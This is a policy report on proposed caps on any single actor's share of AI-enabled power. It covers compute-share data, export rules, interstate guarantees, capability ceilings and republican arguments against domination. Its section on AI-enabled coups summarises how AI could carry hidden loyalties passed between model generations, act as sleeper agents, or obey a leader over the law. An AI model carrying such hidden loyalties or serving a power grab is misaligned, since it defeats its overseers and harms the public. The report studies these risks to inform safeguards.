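# Permanent Caps on Any Single Actor's Share of AI-Enabled Power

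## What is a permanent cap on an actor's share of AI-enabled power?

A permanent cap on an actor's share of AI-enabled power is a lasting rule that forbids any single state, firm, person or AI system from holding more than a fixed fraction of the power that comes from AI. AI-enabled power means the ability to get one's way over others by using AI, whether through force, production, persuasion or control of decisions. Supporters worry that advanced AI could let one party dominate everyone else, perhaps permanently. No government has enacted such a cap and no treaty contains one, so any account of how it would work is partly inference.

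A cap on an actor's share of AI-enabled power must specify four things. The first is what it counts. Nobody can measure power directly, so the cap would have to count a proxy, and the usual candidates are compute (the computing capacity that trains and runs AI systems), military force and decision-making authority. The second is who counts as one actor, which requires an aggregation rule for when to add together the holdings of several parties, such as a parent company and its subsidiary or two allied states. The third is the largest share an actor may hold. The fourth is how hard the cap is to change, which can range from an ordinary statute that the next legislature can repeal to a clause that no lawful procedure can change. A cap is permanent if it has no expiry date and is harder to amend than ordinary law, or impossible to amend.

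The fraction does little without the cap's other parts. If one actor holds *x*, the world total is *X* and the cap is *c*, the rule is *x/X* ≤ *c*. With *c* at 30%, there must be at least four holders, since three at the limit account for only 90%. Two of the four could still act together with 60% between them, and only the aggregation rule determines whether that is a breach. An actor can also exceed the cap without growing. If it holds 25 units out of 100 and its rivals lose 20 in a war or a bankruptcy, it then has 25 out of 80, or 31%. Whoever drafts the cap has to decide whether such an actor must sell, hand over or switch off the excess.

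### Share caps and level caps

A share cap limits an actor's fraction of a total, while a level cap limits an absolute amount or capability, regardless of what others hold. A unit helps in comparing the two, and analysts commonly use the H100-equivalent, the amount of hardware whose peak speed matches that of one Nvidia H100 AI chip.

A share cap might limit a firm to 30% of the world's AI compute, while a level cap might limit it to 5 million H100-equivalents. If the world has 40 million H100-equivalents and the firm holds 8 million, it has 20% of the total, so it meets the share cap but breaks the level cap. If the world has 10 million and the firm holds 4 million, it has 40% of the total, so it meets the level cap but breaks the share cap.

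Growth widens the difference between a share cap and a level cap. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), puts global AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and its growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022. A firm with 5 million H100-equivalents that grew at that rate would have 16.5 million a year later, more than three times the level cap, even though its share would be unchanged.

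The choice between a level cap and a share cap therefore depends on which danger the cap is meant to prevent. A level cap suits a capability that is equally dangerous whoever holds it, such as an AI system's ability to design a pandemic virus. A share cap suits the danger that one party will outmatch all the others, and it lets everyone's capacity grow as long as no one gets too far ahead.

US export law already has an absolute threshold. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, describes a rule that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to ship chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of compute. The threshold stays the same however large the world's stock of compute becomes. It is still some way from a general level cap,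 because exceeding it only triggers a licence requirement and it applies only to Chinese companies.

### Why AI raises the question

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the point that nobody can rule alone, which has long been a check on concentrated power. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to keep the economy going, and all these people can refuse. AI that could replace them would remove the check. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force, and the ruler could eventually do without even the allies who helped them take over.

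Davidson and colleagues use a projection that the largest AI company will have 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030, which at realistic utilisation would perform about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates of the human brain's computation run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI can by then do as much with each operation as a brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a human-level worker around the clock. Both the projection and the brain estimates are partly guesswork, and 100 million H100-equivalents is nearly six times the world's stock by Stanford HAI's count. But even a million workers would be the size of a large army or civil service.

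Davidson and colleagues describe three ways one person or a small group could exploit this. One is open to people who already head institutions. A head of state could press for military AI that puts his own orders first, whatever the law requires, and competition between states could push armies to adopt such systems before safeguards exist. AI systems with the same loyalty in civilian departments would help him with surveillance, censorship and targeting opponents, and so help him establish personal rule more gradually.

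Another route is secret loyalty, in which AI appears to serve the law and the public while covertly advancing someone's interests. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI companies are the most likely source. A chief executive whose research staff was mostly obedient AI could direct it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation would then build the loyalty into the next, and eventually an army would buy the result. Researchers have already demonstrated such "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, on a small scale. Finding a hidden loyalty in a much more capable system could be very hard, particularly for an inspector whose tools lag behind the developer's.

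The remaining route is exclusive access. Once AI outperforms human experts at AI research, the leading project could improve its systems much faster than its rivals, and a few executives or officials within that project might reserve the best systems for themselves, citing security. They could use these systems to design weapons without human engineers who might raise the alarm, or to hack the robots and drones that a state's army already has. They would not need to win over or defeat the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the remaining forces from intervening.

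The argument by Davidson and colleagues depends on AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyber offence, and that can also do physical work through robots. In April 2025 they judged such systems to be far beyond anything then available. They establish a mechanism plausible enough to explain why people look for limits in advance, but they make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. The proposed cap is permanent because a ruler with loyal AI could potentially stay in power indefinitely.

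Most of their recommendations are not caps. They recommend that AI developers write rules against assisting coups into the documents that specify how their models behave, and have several independent groups try to make the models break those rules. Developers should also audit models for secret loyalties, with access to the training data and code, and maintain security that binds their senior executives. They should disclose what their models can do and how they use their compute, and share the capabilities with several independent parties. Governments should require all this by law or contract, and build up enough technical staff in both the legislature and the executive to oversee the leading projects. Governments should also avoid merging AI development into one central project unless other risks make it necessary.

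Two further recommendations to governments come close to a cap. The first is to buy AI for critical systems, especially the military, from several independent providers. This prevents one corrupted developer from supplying the entire force, though with two providers each could still supply half. The second is to ensure that no single person directs enough military AI to stage a coup. This is a level cap on a person, set by the amount of military AI a coup would require rather than by a percentage.

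A share cap would work better against some of the three routes than others. It would help most against exclusive access, where the danger comes from one project being far ahead of the rest. Davidson and colleagues judge the risk significantly higher if a single project leads the field, but they add that several equally capable companies would still leave a serious risk from executives and officials who abuse their positions. A worldwide limit on each state's share would not restrict who commands the machines inside a state. A cap based only on formal ownership would miss secret loyalty, because the hidden controller's systems would be recorded as someone else's. And if a few battalions can be enough to seize power, a 30% limit on one person's share of a country's military AI would be far too high.

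### Who holds compute today

Compute is the proxy for AI power with the best public data. The most familiar figures give the United States about 75% of it, China 15% and the European Union up to 5%. A typical example is *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart from the Japanese bank MUFG, which credits the split to Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve and labels the US share as compute the country "controls".

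The underlying figure is narrower than that. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, found that in May 2025 the United States contained about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work), with China second at 15%. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch's data up to July 2025, cautioned that the Chinese numbers cover only verified systems and are lower bounds. Location is also a weak guide to control, because customers can use many of the systems in Epoch's database remotely through cloud services (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025).

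Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer count by country, which tracks chips through customs records and adds those China makes for itself. It reports that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American lead may be widening. *Chart of the Week*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data, puts the US share of *new* compute at 60 to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

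Measuring compute by who owns it gives yet another distribution. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 25%, equivalent to about 5 million H100s and mostly in chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners.

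China's share depends heavily on what is counted. The 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, perhaps a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk estimates that rented capacity abroad made up about a fifth of China's supply in November 2026. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that Chinese users could access about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total, legally or illegally. That would be 16% of Stanford HAI's world total, and somewhat less of the larger world total by April. ChinaTalk considers its estimate accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

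The owners and users of AI hardware also differ among American firms. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, own very little of the hardware they run on. The December 2025 estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the notes on ownership come from its *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% interval | Who mainly owns it |
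|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX, its parent |

The five together used about 6.1 million, a little over a third of Stanford HAI's world total, and OpenAI used about a tenth. The rest goes to other cloud customers, advertising and recommendation systems, and smaller developers. Epoch AI expects that the top developers may use a much larger share within a few years.

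By these numbers, whether anyone exceeds a 30% cap depends almost entirely on who counts as an actor. No company exceeded it at the end of 2025, by ownership or by use, though Google was within five percentage points. The United States has more than double the capped share if all the compute on a state's territory counts toward that state's total. But the American government does not own those chips, and Epoch's "China" category likewise refers to companies based in China, not to the Chinese state.

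Any such verdict would also soon be out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. If the world's stock grows at the same rate, a year-old register of holdings covers only about 40% of the compute in existence.

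## What limits have been proposed or tried for AI?

None of the best-known limits on AI is a permanent share cap, though some use percentages, some would keep rivals roughly level, and one would last forever. In January 2025, the United States wrote percentage limits on AI compute into its export rules, but it withdrew them four months later.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The US Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule extended export licensing for advanced AI chips to almost the whole world and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain and Japan, could keep buying chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect to be refused licenses. The third group, well over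 a hundred countries including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, each got a quota of chips equivalent to about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027.

The percentage limits applied to companies. A large cloud company that wanted to build data centres abroad without a licence for every shipment could apply for a standing permission. In return, it could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power in countries other than the United States and its close allies, and no more than 7% in any one of those countries. An American company also had to keep at least 50% in the United States. A company with 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Google owned at the end of 2025, could have placed up to 350,000 in the Emirates and up to 1.25 million across the middle group. If it were American, it would have had to keep at least 2.5 million at home.

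The percentages in these rules applied to each firm's own stock of AI chips, not the world's, so a company could have bought every AI chip on earth and still complied if it put them in the right places. The Framework protected the leading country's share, which was that of the United States. If the five American companies that owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 had all worked under the standing permission, they would have had to keep at least 35% of the world total in the United States, more than a 30% cap on any country's share would allow.

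Quotas on other countries are also an indirect way to defend a lead. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead in data centres fragile because of domestic constraints such as grid capacity, and limiting exports does not expand the grid. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Framework, so there is no record of how governments or cloud firms would have behaved under it.

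### Guarantees between rival states

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report for the British research agency ARIA, consider limits that would bind the leader too. They worry about a feedback loop in which the leading state uses its AI to speed up AI research and advance other technologies, until rivals cannot catch up and perhaps cannot rely even on their nuclear weapons as a deterrent. A rival that sees this coming has a reason to attack while it still can. This danger could remain even if an agreement removed all risk of losing control of AI.

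States could give one another a balance-of-power guarantee, an assurance that AI development will not greatly change the relative power of a set of major states. Several versions would rely on a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a proposed tamper-resistant processor that would be attached to an AI chip and could prove or restrict what the chip does. Aarne and Petrie list seven kinds of balance-of-power guarantee, which states could combine.

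One kind of limit caps the technical inputs to AI development, such as the size of a model, the amount of training data or the total number of operations (FLOP). Aarne and Petrie consider this relatively feasible, but better algorithms would keep getting more out of the same inputs. Suppose two states train models under the same cap, and algorithms double in efficiency every year in one state and every two years in the other. After four years, algorithms are 16 times as efficient as at the start in the first state and 4 times in the second, so the first gets four times as much from every operation. The gap could also be self-reinforcing, since a state with more compute overall can use it to run AI systems that search for still better algorithms.

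A cap on the total compute in each state's data centres would weaken that loop by limiting how many such systems a state can run. It would need only effective tracking of the chip supply chain, not flexHEGs. Aarne and Petrie list no separate weakness for this option. However, a state with more efficient algorithms would still pull ahead on the same number of chips.

States could instead limit how well models may score on capability tests, which would account for algorithmic progress directly. The tests would have to work even when developers try to make a strong model look weak, and Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very difficult. Equally capable models also wouldn't guarantee equal power, because a state with ten times the compute could run ten times as many copies of the same model and gain a corresponding economic or military advantage.

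The next three kinds of guarantee work by giving lagging states access or leverage:

- **Shared access.** The leader would have to let others use its best models. FlexHEGs could let other states run a model privately on their own chips without being able to copy it, and could stop the leader from taking it back. Having the chips themselves enforce the duty to share is harder, because it seems to require a trusted third party, much like an escrow agent. Aarne and Petrie think it more likely that states would enforce sharing by other means, and the leader might even charge a market price.
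- **Mutual vetoes.** In the simplest version each bloc could disable much of the others' AI compute by withholding an operating licence. This is a blunt instrument. A veto on particular training runs, or on large new deployments, would be better targeted but harder to build. Nobody would expect to use the veto often; its purpose is to give a lagging state something to bargain with.
- **A joint project.** States would move all frontier development into one shared international effort and use flexHEGs to check that nobody was developing frontier AI outside it. The stated weakness is political, since this asks a great deal of governments today, although sharing or vetoes might gradually lead to it.

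The last of the seven does not restrict AI but limits military forces to roughly their current size, for instance by ruling out a massive build-up of drones. Other states could verify such a limit fairly well without special chips. However, the limit relies on the assumption that a state must build new hardware to turn better AI into military strength, and superior strategy, cyber attacks or persuasion might not require any. Equal numbers of weapons will also not keep states equal if their economies and technology diverge far enough.

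A balance-of-power guarantee is similar in purpose to a share cap, but it could preserve a lead that a cap would reduce. Aarne and Petrie describe an effort to uphold the *current* balance. If the parties measured that balance in compute, the United States might keep the 72% of recent supply that Epoch AI locates there, and the guarantee would only stop it from getting further ahead. A 30% cap would require it to give up more than half of that share. The parties would also have to negotiate what counts as an acceptable balance, which Aarne and Petrie expect to be hard.

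Aarne and Petrie contrast these arrangements with sovereignty guarantees, under which a state promises that its AI development will not threaten others' security, even if it pulls far ahead. The state could promise not to develop technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents, such as highly advanced missile defence. It could also promise not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons, and this promise would protect states without nuclear arms as well. FlexHEGs might verify that military AI will act only in defence, though they call this one of their most speculative ideas.

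The leader gives up far less under a sovereignty guarantee, because it can keep most of the economic benefits of AI. The guarantee is risky for the other states because they can list the technologies that would threaten a deterrent today, but not the ones that AI will invent later. They might have to monitor a rival's entire research system to check for those. By the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, a lagging state would be far behind economically and technologically, and in a poor position to object. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect lagging states to press for a balance-of-power guarantee while their forces and economies still give them leverage, and expect leaders to try instead to make a sovereignty guarantee credible. They call both ideas radical and speculative.

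### Spreading ownership and capability

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) describes a model in which private companies develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments around the world may buy their shares. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. In his example, foreign governments and their citizens, including rivals, could invest in a single American company, "AGI Corp", up to some high limit, "such as 20% for any single country".

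This is a share cap, but it applies only to foreign investors' holdings of one company's stock. It doesn't limit what Americans may hold, or the company itself. In the single-company version, governments could give AGI Corp a big lead by subsidising it, restricting its competitors' access to chips, and waiving antitrust law so that it could buy those competitors. Bostrom also describes a version with several companies, which drops those measures and is closer to the present situation. He does not choose between the two versions.

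Even within AGI Corp, a shareholder with 20% of the shares could have more or less than 20% of the control. Bostrom imagines classes of share that carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, and stresses that the numbers are only illustrations. If the company issued 999,000 shares with one vote each and 1,000 shares with 1,000 votes each, whoever held the second group would own 0.1% of the company and cast just over half the votes. A limit on shareholding would therefore have to cover votes as well, and Bostrom says that both should ideally be spread widely.

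He argues for the model by comparing its inequality with that of nationalisation, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one party has everything. Worldwide share ownership has a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned by the US government would have one of about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake, because about 96% of the world's people would have none. By this measure, open investment is somewhat less unequal than nationalisation, though still very unequal.

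The host government could still block products, or shut down work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards. To restrain the government, Bostrom suggests pledges against nationalisation, preferably written into laws and treaties. He also suggests placing data centres in several countries, which could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its word.

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, goes further towards equal capability. It recommends "Plan A" through a detailed scenario. The project argues that making AI obey would not be enough, since it could leave a tiny group of people, or even one person, in sole control of superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way) for some months.

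Under Plan A, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 to avoid an AI race. Developers publish all their AI research, which lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, and each side can threaten the other's compute if the deal fails. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten by a contributor to the project, calls the joint regulatory regime with China the plan's linchpin. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan on the Effective Altruism Forum, the deal would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. Instead of a global regulator, each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it did.

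The plan also limits how capable AI can become, on a schedule described in ITmedia's Japanese account, *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」* ("Avoiding ruin by AI requires a US–China agreement"). The parties first pause the development of new models but keep using existing ones. From 2030 to 2035 they hold AI at the level of top human experts, and they keep that ceiling until 2039 while researchers work out how to train honest AI reliably and verify the result. They relax the ceiling from 2040. Meanwhile, they spread compute and robot production to third countries so that no state or company has a monopoly.

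Plan A combines a temporary level cap on everyone with a policy of helping others catch up. Publishing methods would remove the advantage of secret algorithms, which Aarne and Petrie identify as a weakness of caps on inputs. It would not equalise compute, so a company with far more chips would still be able to do much more than another company using the same method. Dozens of companies also disperse power less if many of them answer to the same government.

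### Ceilings on capability and speed

Two of the leading AI companies proposed limits on the same day, 30 November 2026. One was OpenAI, whose *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the reason is that humans could lose control of even a system with exactly the goals its makers intended. Developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds.

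OpenAI gives no number for the limit but suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which expresses how well a language model predicts text. If the model assigns probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th of *N* words (strictly, word fragments) that occur, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and would use it alongside other tests. According to People Matters, OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what a model does, which has become harder as models improve.

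The limit is set relative to people in general, so for competing actors it caps the level of intelligence a system can have rather than any actor's share. One company or fifty could have a system at the limit, and one of them could run a hundred times as many copies as the next. Elsewhere, OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* does set out the wider aim of a balance of power in which no single actor or small set of actors can dominate the rest. A ceiling on intelligence would do little by itself to bring that about.

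Altman wrote in a post on X, reproduced by NDTV Profit, that the limits could rise as confidence in safety grew and as people became more capable. Society might keep such a rule permanently while changing the limit many times.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes limiting the speed of AI development. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a general pacing of the frontier. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that the speed limit could require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan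 to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

If developers must wait before using each model to help build the next, a 14-day delay allows at most 26 rounds of improvement in a year, and a 90-day delay allows at most four. The actual numbers would be lower because training also takes time. The rule applies equally to everyone, so it does not close a leader's gap, but it can reduce the advantage the gap gives. A company that is 90 days ahead could fit in at most six extra rounds under a 14-day delay and one under a 90-day delay.

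This report groups a waiting period with level caps because it stays the same regardless of what rivals hold. Amodei does not want parity between states. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, Common Dreams reports. This would be a level cap of zero on one kind of system. It would rule out the most extreme means of domination but leave every actor free to accumulate as much ordinary AI as it could afford.

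### Spectrum caps as a model

Regulators have capped the shares of firms in mobile telephony. Phone companies need radio spectrum, the frequencies that carry their signals, and a company that held most of it could keep others out of the market. In 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred any operator from holding more than 45 megahertz of the roughly 180 then available for mobile service in any one area, or about a quarter. It generally treated an investor with a stake of 20% or more in a licence holder as if the investor held the licence itself. In a 2021 auction, the British regulator Ofcom allowed no operator to end up with more than 37% of the country's mobile spectrum.

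A regulator could apply the FCC's design to compute by estimating the total, capping each company's share at a quarter or a third, and counting large partial stakes in full. At the end of 2025, Google had about 25% of the world's AI compute, which would have put it right at the FCC's 1994 limit.

The analogy with spectrum caps is weaker in two respects. The government issues spectrum licences and knows who has them, whereas companies buy chips from private suppliers. The amount of usable spectrum also changes slowly, so a fixed limit in megahertz stays at nearly the same percentage of the total. Total compute grows so quickly that a fixed limit would soon be a smaller share of it, so the quota would have to be a percentage, and the regulator would have to keep recalculating how much compute that allows.

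The FCC also abandoned its spectrum cap. In 2001 it decided that the market had become competitive enough, raised the limit to 55 megahertz and scheduled the cap's abolition for 2003, after which it reviewed large acquisitions case by case. This is a reasonable way to end a rule that protects consumers, but it would not be a safe way to end a cap meant to prevent permanent domination, because a period in which no one dominated might only show that the cap was working.

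### The proposals compared

Of the limits in the table, only Bostrom's ceiling on shareholding and the spectrum cap are share caps, and neither limits an actor's share of the world's AI power. A cap on national compute could become a share cap if states wrote it as a percentage. Only the Sanders–Casar ban is permanent by design, but it would be an ordinary statute that a later Congress could repeal. FlexHEGs might make an agreement harder to undo. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that accept new rules only when all or most of the parties have signed them cryptographically.

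| Limit | What it restricts | Whom it binds | Number | Duration | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Framework, country quotas | Imports of AI chips | Countries outside the closest allies | About 50,000 H100s each | 2025–2027; withdrawn May 2025 | Level cap |
| AI Diffusion Framework, location rules | Where a firm puts its compute | Cloud firms with standing permission | 7%, 25% and 50% of the firm's own compute | Withdrawn May 2025 | Percentage, but no cap on the firm's size |
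| Balance-of-power guarantees (Aarne and Petrie) | Inputs, compute, capability or military size; or access, vetoes and a joint project | A set of major states | For the states to negotiate | While the agreement holds | Mostly level caps |
| Sovereignty guarantees (Aarne and Petrie) | Technology that threatens other states | The state that gives the guarantee | None | While the agreement holds | Limit on particular capabilities |
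| Open global investment (Bostrom) | Shares in an AGI company | Each foreign country | Perhaps 20% | Open-ended | Share cap on ownership |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Capability of AI systems | Companies in participating countries | Level of top human experts | Relaxed from 2040 | Temporary level cap |
| Limits relative to people (OpenAI) | Capability of superintelligence | AI developers | None yet | Rises over time | Level cap |
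| Waiting period (Amodei) | Use of new models to build successors | Frontier developers | 60–90 days | Open-ended | Speed limit, the same for all |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligent AI | Anyone under US law | Zero | Permanent | Level cap |
| FCC spectrum cap | Mobile spectrum in one area | Phone operators | 45 of about 180 MHz | 1994–2003 | Share cap |

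## Why object to dominant power even in good hands?

Most of the proposed limits respond to the fear that a dominant actor would abuse its position. That fear may not move someone who trusts the likely leader, say a stable democracy or a conscientious company. Republican political philosophers object to dominance on a ground that does not depend on abuse. (The name refers to a tradition of thought about free states that goes back to ancient Rome, and has no connection with the American party.)

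### The slave with a kind master

The modern argument comes mainly from the philosopher Philip Pettit, the historian Quentin Skinner and the political theorist Frank Lovett. Pettit makes it in *Republicanism* (1997) and *On the People's Terms* (2012). Skinner traced the idea to Roman law, under which a slave was someone who lived in another person's power, regardless of how that person behaved.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, builds the argument from a single choice. Another agent interferes with your choice by removing an option, replacing it with a worse one (for instance by attaching a penalty), deceiving you about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates your choice if it has the power to interfere more or less at will, whether or not it ever does. If an employer could sack staff for their political opinions but lets them speak freely at election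 time, they can speak only because the employer permits it.

Many powers to interfere with other people's choices are too trivial to matter. Pettit holds that a power dominates a person, and not just a single choice, only if it threatens the basic liberties. These are the choices people need to live well in their society, such as speaking, associating, moving house and making contracts. He considers people adequately protected if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference because of anyone's power to interfere.

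A slave with a kind master may be able to do as he likes all his life, but only if the master stays kind, so he has reason to flatter the master and to guess what might displease him. Republican political theorists accept that he is better off than the slave of a cruel master, but they deny that he is free, because nothing except the master's own will stops the master from interfering.

An actor that could overpower all others but chooses not to still holds a master's position over them. Suppose a state's AI could disable every other country's armed forces within a day, and the state sincerely promised never to use it. Other governments would still consider that state's reaction when setting trade rules, forming alliances and deciding which dissidents to shelter, and a count of actual attacks would not capture this influence.

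However, the argument covers only power that an agent already has, which Pettit distinguishes from power it might acquire. He adds that the agent must know of its power for it to count. On his account, a country that received 72% of the recent supply of AI compute but cannot currently overpower a nuclear-armed rival does not dominate that rival. It might come to dominate it later, and how much that matters depends on how likely it is.

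A cap meant to prevent dominance would therefore bind actors who do not yet dominate anyone. To defend such a cap, a republican must also argue that institutions should make non-domination as probable as possible. Lovett and Pettit (2019) accept that claim in *Preserving Republican Freedom*.

### From persons to states

Pettit extended the argument to international relations in "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010). Citizens may control their own government, but if a foreign power can override that government at will, they still depend on that power's permission. Their freedom therefore requires that no other state, corporation or international agency dominate the state that represents them. Pettit favoured common rules, international forums and alliances among weaker states as remedies, but he did not propose a maximum size for the strongest state.

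Pettit also confined the claim to states that represent their people. *The Domination of States*, an article on the republican law of peoples, argues against this restriction because whoever dominates a state, representative or not, also dominates its people, at least in their power to decide their own constitution. This matters for AI because China is the country most likely to object to American dominance. Under Pettit's restriction, an autocracy could not make this claim against a dominant democracy. If the article is right, the democracy would still wrong the autocracy's people, and could not excuse its dominance on the ground that their government doesn't represent them.

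### Harrington's ceiling on land

In *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), a plan for a thinly disguised England, the English republican James Harrington proposed a cap on land ownership, which he saw as the material basis of power. He argued that the form of a government follows the distribution of land, because whoever owns the land can feed an army. In his view, if one man owns about three-quarters of the land, he will rule as an absolute monarch. If a nobility owns most of it, the country will have a mixed monarchy. A commonwealth can last only if ownership is spread so widely that neither one man nor a few outweigh the rest.

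Harrington's "agrarian law" would have kept land ownership spread out. Nobody in Oceana could acquire land that brought their income from land above £2,000 a year, and larger existing estates would break up as fathers divided them among their sons. He estimated the country's total rents at about £10 million, so the land would always have at least 5,000 owners. Like the limits on spectrum, the law is a level cap in form but would have worked much like a share cap, in this case 0.02% of total rents.

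The kind master example explains why uncontrolled power is objectionable, and Harrington gives a reason to limit the resources behind it. If one party could defeat everyone responsible for enforcing the constitution, the constitution would constrain that party only as long as the party consented. The same objection applies to a leader who offers legal promises instead of a cap.

England never adopted the law, so nobody knows whether it would have preserved a republic. Harrington accepted that money could matter as much as land in small trading states such as Genoa and Holland, where a ceiling on land would have left much of the power uncapped. His 5,000 owners would also have been a tiny part of the population, and the law was much better suited to protecting the republic from a king or a clique than to protecting labourers from their landlords.

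### Could a coalition dominate everyone anyway?

In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) argues that no arrangement of institutions could free anyone from domination. He imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom can interfere with him alone, though any two can together. If one master is willing to interfere and the other two are kind, the slave is safe only as long as neither kind master changes their mind, and Simpson thinks he is plainly unfree. If all three are kind, two would have to change their minds before they could interfere, but the slave still has only their goodwill to rely on.

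Everyone who lives in society is in a similar position, since some group of neighbours could always band together against them. Simpson's example is a Dalit, a member of the lowest group in the Indian caste order, who draws water from a village well that the upper castes also use. If the villagers have all sincerely rejected caste, he is safe, but only because of their convictions, and republicans do not count a kind master's convictions as protection.

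Pettit cannot simply dismiss the power of unformed groups, because he relies on it himself. In his theory, the people keep the state in check because they can resist it together, by revolution if necessary. Simpson argues that if the people can do this, they can also crush any individual, and if they can't, the state dominates them all. Simpson concludes that freedom must rest partly on other people's civic virtue.

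Lovett and Pettit reply that a group needs more than strength and ill will to have the power to act. They describe a woman who runs through a park every evening. Two of her neighbours would each like to attack her and could succeed together, but neither knows what the other wants, and asking would be risky. Lovett and Pettit say the neighbours lack the ability to attack, and so do not dominate her, until they know of their shared wish and have a plan. The white customers of a café in the segregated American South did dominate a black visitor, because each knew the others would help throw him out.

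By the same reasoning, a people can be ready to resist a government without being ready to persecute an individual at random. Civic groups, shared norms and the memory of past protests prepare them to resist, and the same norms would lead most of them to oppose a persecutor. Pettit compares them to drivers, who together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no joint plan to attack cyclists.

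This reply is good for a society of millions of people but much weaker for a world where a share cap has left four or five great powers. Lovett and Pettit concede that three masters might find it very easy to form an alliance, and that the slave could have good reason to fear them. They deny only that this fear amounts to domination before the alliance is possible in practice. Great powers know one another's strength and already have channels for making plans, so smaller states would be closer to the slave's position than to the runner's. A cap on each power would protect smaller states only if something also stopped the powers from combining, which depends partly on what counts as one actor under the cap.

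### Is the real complaint about risk, or about rank?

Other critics think republicans have misdescribed what is wrong with the kind master. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, whose objections Simpson summarises, hold that an ordinary idea of freedom as non-interference can explain everything of value here if it accounts for how probable interference is over time. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but spends his life foraging and meditating alone. Kramer says the giant dominates them but does not make them less free.

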